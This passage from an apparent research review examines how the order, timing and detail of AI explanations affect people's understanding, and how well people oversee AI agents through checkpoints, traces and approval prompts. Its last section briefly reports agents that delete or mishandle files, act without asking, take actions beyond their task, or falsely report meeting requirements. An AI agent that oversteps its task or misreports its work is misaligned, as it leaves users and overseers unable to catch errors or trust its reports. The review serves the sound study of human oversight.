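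| Rated accuracy and trustworthiness (out of 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

Order had a clear effect only on the hard photos, where people who saw many mistakes early agreed less with wrong boxes. They seemed unaware of this effect, since their ratings of the classifier matched everyone else's.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that users' feedback was improving the model, and all three groups saw the same 40 photos, with 60% of boxes correct. Accuracy in this second session averaged 0.78 in every group. Agreement was 0.63 in the group that had started with 40% correct boxes and 0.61 in the group that had started with 80%, not a significant difference. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an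 update. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every group was told about the update.

They conclude that order is not a significant problem for this kind of work, which is reasonable for developers who want good corrections. The effect appeared on only 8 of the 40 photos and did not noticeably change the quality of the corrections. A five-point gap on a fifth of the photos changes overall agreement by about one point.

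But the effect looks larger when measured in other ways. Half of the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by a quarter, so even someone who corrected every box perfectly would score about 0.125 for agreement. On the hard photos, the group that saw mistakes early scored 0.065 above that level, and the other two groups scored 0.115 above it. Seeing mistakes early may therefore have cut undue agreement by around 40%. Going by the paper's figures, the gap between the groups is also about half a standard deviation, similar to the effect on errors in the kitchen study.

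### Whether the two studies disagree

In both studies, early mistakes seem to have made people more cautious. The studies differ on whether this caution improved people's work, which the differences between their tasks could well explain.

In the kitchen study, students had to open and watch videos to check the tool. Its misses were especially hard to find because the list of non-matches was usually longer. A student who trusted the tool could accept its lists without doing this. In the face task, people looked at every photo anyway and had only six seconds for each, so trusting the classifier saved them little work.

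The kitchen tool also had stable strengths and weaknesses that students could learn. Participants in the face task did not have to predict where the next box would go, so the task cannot show whether order affects understanding of a model.

With about 55 students for each order, the kitchen study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.53 standard deviations. Its significant effects were all smaller than that, and studies with too few participants to detect an effect reliably tend to exaggerate its size when they do find it.

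Order probably matters most when users decide for themselves how much to check. In this respect, a loan officer with forty files to clear is more like the students in the kitchen study than like the people correcting face boxes.

### A general rule first, exceptions later

Teaching the simpler part first can also help people learn. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people learned to merge lists and to sort a list. Merging is one step in an efficient way of sorting. Those who learned merging first understood sorting better. Adding explanations to the merging lesson brought no further benefit.

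Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, applied a similar idea to a model that estimates house prices. Their explanation starts with a base formula for houses under 2,500 square feet. In thousands of dollars, with area in thousands of square feet, it is

price = 25 × bathrooms + 95 × area + 140 × grade + 3.1 × age − 917

Grade is a rating of building quality from 6 to 13. A 40-year-old house of grade 7, with two bathrooms and 2,000 square feet, comes to 50 + 190 + 980 + 124 − 917 = 427, or $427,000.

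The explanation keeps this formula for larger houses and lists only what changes. The factor for area rises by 120, from 95 to 215, and the fixed amount falls by 371, from −917 to −1,288. The factor for age also rises slightly, but this example ignores that. If the same house had 4,000 square feet, the estimate would be 50 + 860 + 980 + 124 − 1,288 = 726, or $726,000.

Remembering only half of an exception can lead to a larger error than forgetting all of it. Someone who forgot the exception and used the base formula for the large house would get $617,000, which is $109,000 too low. Someone who remembered the higher factor for area but not the lower fixed amount would get an answer that is $371,000 too high.

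The training procedure keeps the list of changes short by penalising every change, so small ones tend to disappear. This makes the explanation slightly less accurate. The incremental explanation differs from the model's predicted price by $54,000 on average, compared with $49,000 for two separate formulas and $68,000 for a single formula covering all houses.

In a study of 160 people, Bo and colleagues tested these three kinds of explanation and a fourth that gave each house its own formula. Another 336 people had failed a screening test on using the factors, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with arithmetic. For each of 30 houses, participants estimated the price the model would give with the factors hidden, estimated it again with the explanation visible, and then saw the answer. The first estimate therefore measured what they had retained from earlier houses.

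| Average error in estimating the model's price | Single formula | Other three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation hidden | $270,100 | $172,600 |
| Explanation visible | $145,100 | $66,000 |

The hidden test is better evidence of understanding because people could copy the price estimate included in the visible explanation. For large houses in the hidden test, people who had seen incremental explanations or two separate formulas came about $105,000 closer than people who had seen a different formula for every house.

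The incremental explanation did not produce significantly better understanding than two separate formulas. When people had to recall the numbers themselves, the only notable differences were for the fixed amount, and even there the incremental explanation's lead over separate formulas was not significant. Its advantage was speed, as people who had it or the single formula took about 47 seconds per hidden estimate, compared with 56 for the other two groups. A larger benefit for memory was perhaps unlikely, since the incremental explanation has only two fewer numbers to learn than the separate formulas (eight rather than ten).

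The experiment also provides little evidence about the best teaching order. Everyone began with a tutorial on the single formula, and the researchers drew each person's 30 houses at random from both size groups. They varied whether the explanation described large houses as a change to the base formula or as a separate case. They tested memory only within one session, in which people saw the explanation again for every house.

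### Fitting the order to the reader

The best order for the sentences in an explanation may differ between people. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, asked 122 people to write about four situations, such as choosing a phone plan. Software estimated which kinds of information each person emphasised, for example price or availability. The same people later read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a workshop and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. Among people who read in the same language, only the order of the sentences differed.

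People answered two questions about each explanation after it had disappeared. They got 86.5% right when the explanation's order followed their own earlier writing, 66.0% when it followed another participant's, and 63.9% when it followed the average of all the others. When a language model chose the order based on the person's profile and the new topic, they got 73.0% right.

This is rare evidence that a system can use a person's earlier text to improve test scores without adding information. But a gain of 20 points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people could reread as often as they liked, and it needs replication. Also, the questions were about facts in the explanation, so people could score well without understanding how the recommender worked.

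### When rereading could change a first impression

None of these experiments let people reread a record of earlier cases, so we can only infer whether doing so would change their first impressions. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the closest test, by Lau and Coiera. Their interface rearranged documents to counteract the order in which people had first seen them, and the order effect disappeared. A record of AI explanations might weaken first impressions in the same way if it shows old cases in a new order.

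Suppose the loan officer's first ten verdicts were correct and five of the next ten were wrong. If her record marks the mistakes and starts with the newest files, she sees that half of the recent verdicts were wrong. If it starts with the oldest and she stops after ten, she again sees only correct verdicts. A record that doesn't mark mistakes would help little in either order, because a wrong verdict can look like a right one.

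Rereading could also reinforce a false belief, because people tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) links this confirmation bias to first impressions. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found that explanations changed how people thought about a problem, but that confirmation bias let misconceptions persist and even accumulate. Their research included property experts estimating apartment prices. A loan applicant who believes only her debts matter could search the chat for "debts", find several messages, and never see the one about her job.

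Rereading could correct people's first impressions of a model or reinforce them. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same cases, with the model's mistakes early for one group and late for the other. Half of each group would then reread the cases while the other half spent the same amount of time on an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone would predict the model's next verdicts. The order of the cases should affect these predictions less among people who reread if rereading corrects first impressions, and more if it reinforces them.

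The face experiments offer tentative evidence that people reset their expectations when they hear about a model update. If they do, an old record could bring back their earlier impression. The loan officer might reread last month's mistakes and distrust a model that no longer makes them.

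## Interviews and surveys on what users want

In interviews and surveys, people often say that an AI system should give a short explanation first and more detail on request. They differ on when the short explanation is enough, and many of them were describing systems they had never used.

### When explanations should appear

The largest of these studies concerns augmented-reality glasses, which lay computer images over the wearer's view. In *XAIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed 506 people pictures and descriptions of five everyday scenes in which the glasses recommended something, such as a podcast for the drive to work or a recipe for dinner. People said whether they wanted an explanation and, if so, when, at what length and in what form. The researchers then interviewed 20 of them for an hour each.

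Almost 90% of participants wanted explanations, but only 13.8% wanted them all the time. Most (63.4%) wanted them only when needed, which interviewees said was mainly when a recommendation was new to them or seemed wrong. The preferred format also depended on the situation. For driving, people preferred spoken explanations to visual ones by a wide margin.

An explanation given "only when needed" could come when the wearer asks for it or when the glasses detect that she looks puzzled. The survey's options (always or often, depending on context, rarely or never) did not separate the two. Xu and colleagues recommend that the glasses wait for a request by default, as experts in their design workshops advised. They recommend explaining without a request when the wearer has attention to spare and at least one other condition holds: she is surprised, she is unfamiliar with the result, or the AI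 is uncertain. For example, a reminder to take an umbrella on a sunny morning should come with the afternoon forecast.

Waiting for a request is riskier than it sounds, because people often don't make one, as the face-matching experiments showed.

Professionals also want control over timing. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, wanted optional, unobtrusive advice. They also wanted to reopen the explanations after the operation, and one saw a use for them "as a debriefing tool". The timing experiments mostly compare explanations shown just before or after a decision, but a perfusionist in a crisis might be better served by one she can read an hour later.

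### How much to show at once

Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, asked 60 people about a proposed system that would summarise patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals and explain why it classed a review as positive or negative. About 84% said it was important to understand the reason. For the format of the explanation, 45% chose text combined with pictures or keywords, 27% text alone, 20% highlighted keywords and 8% graphs alone.

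In their own words, 17 respondents said that complexity would put them off, and five complained about too much information. One said the system would be useless if it was harder than skimming the reviews. The respondents were unusually well prepared, since 95% had a degree and 70% reported at least intermediate knowledge of AI. Patients with less experience might be even less willing to work through a complicated explanation.

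Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care during their normal shifts, and separately interviewed six AI experts. From this and earlier theory, they derived design principles for "Explanatory AI", which should explain why a recommendation makes sense for the job, not just how a model computed it.

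The researchers noted that staff often read only the first sentence of a long text and preferred guidance to seeing everything at once. One of the proposed designs, a screen for handing patients over to the next shift, therefore shows urgent cases first and has a button for full details. The screen is an illustration, and the researchers have not tested it with nurses.

Both teams recommend layered explanations, which start with a short explanation and offer more detail underneath. But the support for layers comes largely from experts. In the healthcare-review study, one of five AI experts who answered open questions online proposed beginning with a simple summary. Alamoudi and Solaiman write that the survey showed the same preference, but the format options they report are about text and pictures, not layers. In the home-care study, an AI expert asked for information to arrive progressively.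 The nursing staff wanted guidance, which layers could provide, but so could a colleague or a short video.

Some users want more detail at the start. In the augmented-reality survey, 48.3% said they would find detailed explanations useful. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked eight specialists who mark short awakenings in sleep recordings how much detail they wanted. Six chose medium, two chose detailed and nobody chose brief.

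Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta and showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts about which fluid to give an infected patient. Seven of the 11 preferred the fuller explanation, and two preferred a short one with a link. These preferences are only a rough guide, because the alerts in each pair differed in several ways and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every user wants a short explanation first.

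### Urgency, fatigue and expertise

The same person may want different amounts of detail at different times. According to the home-care notes, staff tolerated more on quiet evening shifts, but "during busy times, users only want the bottom line". One nurse said, "If I work ten shifts in a row, I just go on autopilot". It was a different participant who read only the first sentence, so the study does not show that tiredness caused the skipping. The link is plausible, though, and fits the theory that an explanation can help someone who is fresh and overwhelm the same person later.

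In emergencies, some clinicians want no explanation. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians who read heart tracings said that an emergency leaves no time to reason about a computer's output. One said, "I actually want to know less". Most did not mind how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases. Two thought that junior staff needed them more than senior staff. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less once clinicians know the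 tool.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the sleep specialists, though experienced, wanted more than a brief explanation. The conflict may be partly because "expertise" can mean knowledge of the job, of AI in general, or of a particular tool. A loan officer with 20 years' experience may already know why debts matter, but on her first day with a new model she doesn't know where it makes mistakes.

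The augmented-reality survey also suggests that these kinds of knowledge are linked to opposite preferences about explanations. People who knew more about AI were keener on the most popular kinds of explanation, such as what data the system used and how it worked. But about a tenth of those who worked on AI wanted no explanations, mainly because they already knew the algorithms. A "beginner" or "expert" setting would therefore be a poor way to choose how much detail to show, unless it specified what the person was expert in.

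### Why preferences cannot replace a test

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but don't help the user act, in a task about planning Social Security benefits. Users reported being satisfied with the placebo explanations. Tests identified the useful explanations better than satisfaction ratings did, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance.

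People's own sense that they have understood is not much better evidence of understanding. In the experiment with curves and heatmaps, Baer and colleagues also asked people whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they did, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. With fully accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed. Averaged across groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with the number of correct predictions.

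The home-care notes also record that some staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even when they did not fully understand the system's logic. A designer who gave people what they liked could therefore make explanations more confident instead of clearer. Meske and colleagues say that their study provides no evidence that Explanatory AI improves comprehension or decisions. They also warn that a layered design could hide a caveat that a nurse needs.

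Users may also have aims other than understanding. When two methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert, the intensive-care clinicians were not greatly concerned as long as the alerts were accurate. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to check on a patient. But at least one set of reasons may have misdescribed the model, and relying on it could mislead a clinician about when the next alert would be wrong.

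Another problem with interviews is that they draw attention to explanations people might otherwise ignore. Spillner and colleagues raise the same concern about tests, asking how to measure understanding without prompting people to read more carefully than usual. One partial solution is to observe what people do before asking them questions.

### What news readers said and where they looked

A laboratory study of news readers used both interviews and surveys. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus and gave each of them 12 short articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The first four articles had no notice about AI. For the other eight, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that also described the AI's tasks and the human editors' review of the article, and gave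 an address for reporting errors.

The researchers told everyone to read the notices, but six people said they had missed or skipped them in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, so the results come from 34 people who were more attentive than many ordinary readers.

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* reports eye-tracking data, usable for 30 of the 34 readers, and the readers' workload ratings. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports what the same readers thought of the articles.

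| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time eyes rested on the text (no notice = 100) | 100 | 110 | 93 |
| Eye movements per article | 208 | 222 | 187 |
| Reported workload (out of 30) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Readers who preferred this notice | – | 11 | 22 |

(One reader's preference depended on how much the AI had done.)

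In interviews, readers said that one-line notices were quick to read and took less effort, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly between one-line and detailed notices. Readers with one-line notices looked at the text for about 19% longer and made 18% more eye movements than those with detailed notices. The eye-tracking covered the whole article, and a single line is too short to account for the difference, so these readers apparently spent more effort on the article itself.

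The short notice may have left readers wondering what the AI had done, as the researchers suggest, but the evidence for any effect is weaker than the published significance tests imply. The reported effect sizes and test statistics fit an analysis of over 100 separate readings per group, although each group had only about 15 people. If each reading was counted separately, one slow reader counted eight times. The average viewing time without a notice also lies almost midway between the averages for the two notices, as one would expect if the notices had no effect and the one-line group contained slower readers. Comparing each person's later reading with their own first four articles would be a fairer test.

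Twice as many readers preferred the detailed notice as the short one, but detailed notices lowered trust in the lifestyle articles. They also reduced the share of readers willing to subscribe, and this drop was significant for the articles that AI had largely written. Trusting an article less can be a sensible response to learning that AI wrote most of it, so the lower trust doesn't mean the detailed notice failed.

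None of these measures shows which notice people understood better. Longer viewing could mean confusion, curiosity or more careful reading. Asking readers whether a person had checked the article before publication would have helped. Only the detailed notice contained the answer, so readers of the one-line version would have had to guess.

Fifteen of the 34 readers, including eight of the 11 who preferred a single line, suggested a short notice that opens into a longer one. The study did not test this design. Readers would first see a single line, the version that seemed to take the most visual effort, so its wording matters. A line such as "AI wrote the first draft and an editor checked it" is about as short as those in the study and tells many readers what they would otherwise have to click to find out.

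## Tests of whether delivery helps people oversee AI

Someone who oversees an AI system has to notice that something is wrong, find out where it went wrong, and step in in time to correct it. Suppose the bank gives its loan officer an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself. The agent reads an applicant's payslips, works out her income and debts, runs the scoring model and sends the applicant the decision. At the second step it mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, which makes every later figure wrong. The officer may notice that the income looks too high for the job, but she still has to trace the mistake to the payslip before the decision goes out.

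The way the agent reports its work could help or hinder each of these. A pause before the letter is sent gives the officer time to intervene, but if the agent also pauses before every harmless step, she may get used to clicking "approve" without checking. Seeing one step at a time could help her find the misread payslip, as it may have helped students find faulty steps in maths solutions, but a slow review won't help if the letter goes out before she finishes. A full record contains the mistake, but she would have to find it among hundreds of correct lines.

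In practice, people oversee agents at several points. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the results afterwards. Most experiments test only one of these stages.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must supply a system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

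- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, including to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

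These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

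The article doesn't specify when an explanation should appear, how often a system should pause or what share of errors an overseer should catch. It requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and people who know about a bias may still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the bank, not the company that built the system, decides the loan officer's workload.

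### How often an agent should stop for a check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people each supervise commercial agents on five tasks. People usually looked at the final result. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers call this sequence confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

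Their model finds the checkpoints that make the expected time as short as possible. It uses these quantities:

- *i* is the last step the user has confirmed as correct, and *j* is the step after which the agent next stops for a check.
- *p* is the probability that the agent gets a step right.
- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm the work at a checkpoint.
- *d* is the time needed to inspect one step during diagnosis.
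- *f* is the time needed to tell the agent how to fix a mistake.
- *r* is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- *V*(*i*) is the shortest expected time from step *i* to the end, if all later checks are in the best places.

The full model allows different values for every step. If they are all the same, the expected time from step *i* with the next check after step *j* is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*ʲ⁻ⁱ · *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*ᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ (1 − *p*) · [(*m* − *i*) *d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) *r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

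where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could occur. The user always spends *c* on the check. If all the steps since the last check are right, only the time from *j* onwards remains. If the first error was at step *m*, the user inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the fix, and the agent redoes everything from *m* to *j*, because the error has spoiled the later steps too. The process then continues from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right. A computer can solve this by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

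Suppose the bank's agent has eight steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. The officer takes 10 seconds to do a check, 3 to inspect a step and 15 to explain a fix, and the agent takes 20 seconds to redo a step. These figures are invented. The table shows the seconds that checks and repairs add to the agent's first run. The middle columns assume the agent makes at most one mistake. The last column uses the formula, with the checks kept in the same places after a correction.

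| Checks after | No error | Error at step 2 | Error at step 7 | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 only | 10 | 181 | 96 | 122 |
| Steps 4 and 8 | 20 | 111 | 94 | 93 |
| Steps 3, 6 and 8 | 30 | 101 | 98 | 90 |
| Every step | 80 | 128 | 128 | 123 |

If the agent misreads the payslip at step 2 and the officer checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 of the 181 seconds. If the officer checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three. Checking every step is about as slow on average as checking once, because most checks find no errors.

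The formula assumes that the user recognises every error at the next checkpoint. But in 5 of the 40 trials that Zhou and colleagues watched, people missed an error. In three of these, they saw that the result was odd but couldn't find the first mistake. A missed error could be worse with checkpoints than without them, because the model treats everything before a confirmed checkpoint as correct. If the officer approves the income figure after step 4 and the final result looks wrong, she will search only steps 5 to 8 and won't reopen the payslip.

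The model also counts only time. In the researchers' simulations of a 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when the agent was right 99% of the time. A single check at the end makes sense if any mistake can be redone, but it would come too late if the agent had wrongly deleted a file or sent a letter at step 5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include factors besides time and require checks before high-stakes actions.

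### Faster repairs in the experiment

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played a cooking game (16 steps). Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. Each person also did one extra trial in which the agent made no mistake.

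| | Check at the end | Model's checkpoints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (average seconds) | 265 | 229 | −14% |
| Shopping | 273 | 225 | −17% |
| Image editing | 233 | 216 | −7% |
| Cooking game | 314 | 265 | −16% |

The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred a single check. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

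The average time saving is probably too high for the agents the researchers had in mind. At the success rates in their model, an agent would finish each of these tasks without error about a third of the time, and checkpoints can only add time to an error-free run. In the experiment, only one trial in seven was error-free. Waiting for the agent also took up 78% of the total time, so a faster agent would leave less time to save.

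The paper doesn't report how often people missed an error in either condition, which is its main limitation for oversight. Although 81% of participants agreed that checkpoints reduced errors, that is their impression. The results show that people can repair a mistake sooner if the agent stops soon after making it, which helps them intervene in time, but not that people notice more mistakes.

### Questions during planning, research and writing

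An agent can also stop to ask what the user wants. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared asking questions at different stages of a research task, in which an agent plans an investigation, searches the web and writes a report. They gave the agents shortened requests and scored each report by how closely it matched a target report written for the full request. The scores below are averages over 30 tasks for two models.

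| When the agent could ask | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| Planning only (one round) | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| Research only (up to three rounds) | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Writing only (one round) | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| All stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

One round of questions during planning helped more than up to three rounds during research. This fits the confirmation model, in which early misunderstandings do the most harm because they affect everything that follows.

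However, the "user" in all of these comparisons was another language model, GPT-5.1, which could see the target report. The comparisons therefore did not test the effects of human fatigue, misread questions or approval without reading. People took part only in a small additional test, where two of them answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks. The average score rose from 71.3 without feedback to 76.8 with theirs, compared with 78.4 with simulated feedback. That test did not compare the stages, so the study provides no evidence about when a person should be asked. It also did not measure whether the two people understood the agent's work or could find errors in it.

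### Finding errors in an agent's record

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 technology workers, to test whether people catch an AI agent's errors. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Half of those users noticed the problem but still didn't get the right figure.

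The second study compared summaries of the record. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text cited its evidence, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The formats came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people's reasons suggest that showing the process can mislead them. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked sensible, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". Our loan officer could make the same mistake, since she would also have read the payslips and added up the income.

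For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant screenshot. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted (implied by the averages) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
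| Seconds taken when people caught an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the new interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Their published averages imply that people missed the same number of errors with both interfaces. The small difference in overall accuracy arose because people using the ordinary record wrongly rejected two correct answers. People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident about the errors they missed. The study had so few participants that the new interface could still moderately reduce or increase the number of missed errors.

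The green ticks in the checklist may explain some of the confidence. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. Fluent chatbot answers may have encouraged overreliance in the loan experiment in a similar way.

Even people who study such records closely can disagree about them. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators read a sample of agent records and judged, among other things, whether the agent had verified its work. Their agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Even a complete record can therefore leave readers unsure whether the agent checked anything.

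### When nothing looks wrong

Records and summaries help only people who decide to look at them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied that decision with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement. The initial instructions warned people that the tests covered only basic functions.

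People readily identified the faults that the test exposed, but they fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a system that asked "are you sure?" would have caught few of these mistakes.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the fault, so this doesn't prove that slowing everyone down would help. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading, so counting clicks would be a poor way to tell whether someone is supervising carefully.

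The experiment also measured whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. People fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this is right, the effect of a visible failure fades after a single success, and designers can't rely on one early failure to keep people alert. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and having seen a visible failure made no difference overall, so the pattern needs a larger test.

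People fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They saw the results of their earlier work in between, which suggests that feedback on missed errors is worth testing as training, but practice alone could also explain the gain.

### Approving actions out of habit

Many agents ask for permission before they act. This is a good time to intervene because nothing has happened yet, but the request often includes little information about the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what is in the file.

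Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the agent acted without asking, often because the user had switched off the prompts, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't be used to estimate how often approval prevents harm.

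In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people decided whether an agent could take actions that went beyond its task. One group judged actions as they came up and approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%). Another group first wrote their own rules for the agent. When their rules required them to decide on an overreaching action themselves, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases (67%).

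The second group saw only the actions that their own rules had sent to them, so they answered a different selection of prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that writing the rules made people careless. Neither figure measures how often people approved actions out of habit, because someone may approve a bad action after careful thought. Still, a prompt that lets through two in five overreaching actions is a weak safeguard, even when it appears at the right time.

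Changing when people are asked may also affect which problems they see more than their ability to correct them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### From short tasks to long-running agents

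The laboratory tasks were realistic in length for their time. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed agent developers between July and October 2025. Of the agents in use or on trial, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is close to the 8 to 16 steps in the checkpoint experiment. For agents like these, there is reasonable evidence that checking soon after a likely error saves time.

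Checkpoints could save far more time when an agent works for hours than in the laboratory. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It would finish without an error in about 37% of runs, much like the agents in the checkpoint experiment. Someone who spent three seconds on each step would need 50 minutes to inspect the whole record. With ten evenly spaced checks, each search would cover only 100 steps and take five minutes at most. But none of these experiments tested whether a person can tell at a glance that the last 100 steps went well.

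Errors were also common in the laboratory. Half of the answers in the linked-checklist study and six in seven runs in the checkpoint experiment were wrong, and participants had been told to look for mistakes. A loan officer whose agent has been right for three weeks has much less reason to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which oversight matters most. If so, the laboratory results probably overstate how many errors people would catch in everyday work.

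The evidence therefore doesn't show that better delivery makes long-running agents safer to supervise. To test this, researchers could have people supervise an agent for several weeks as part of their normal work, plant a few errors, and give checkpoints to only half of the people. They could then compare the share of errors each group stopped before the agent did something it couldn't undo.
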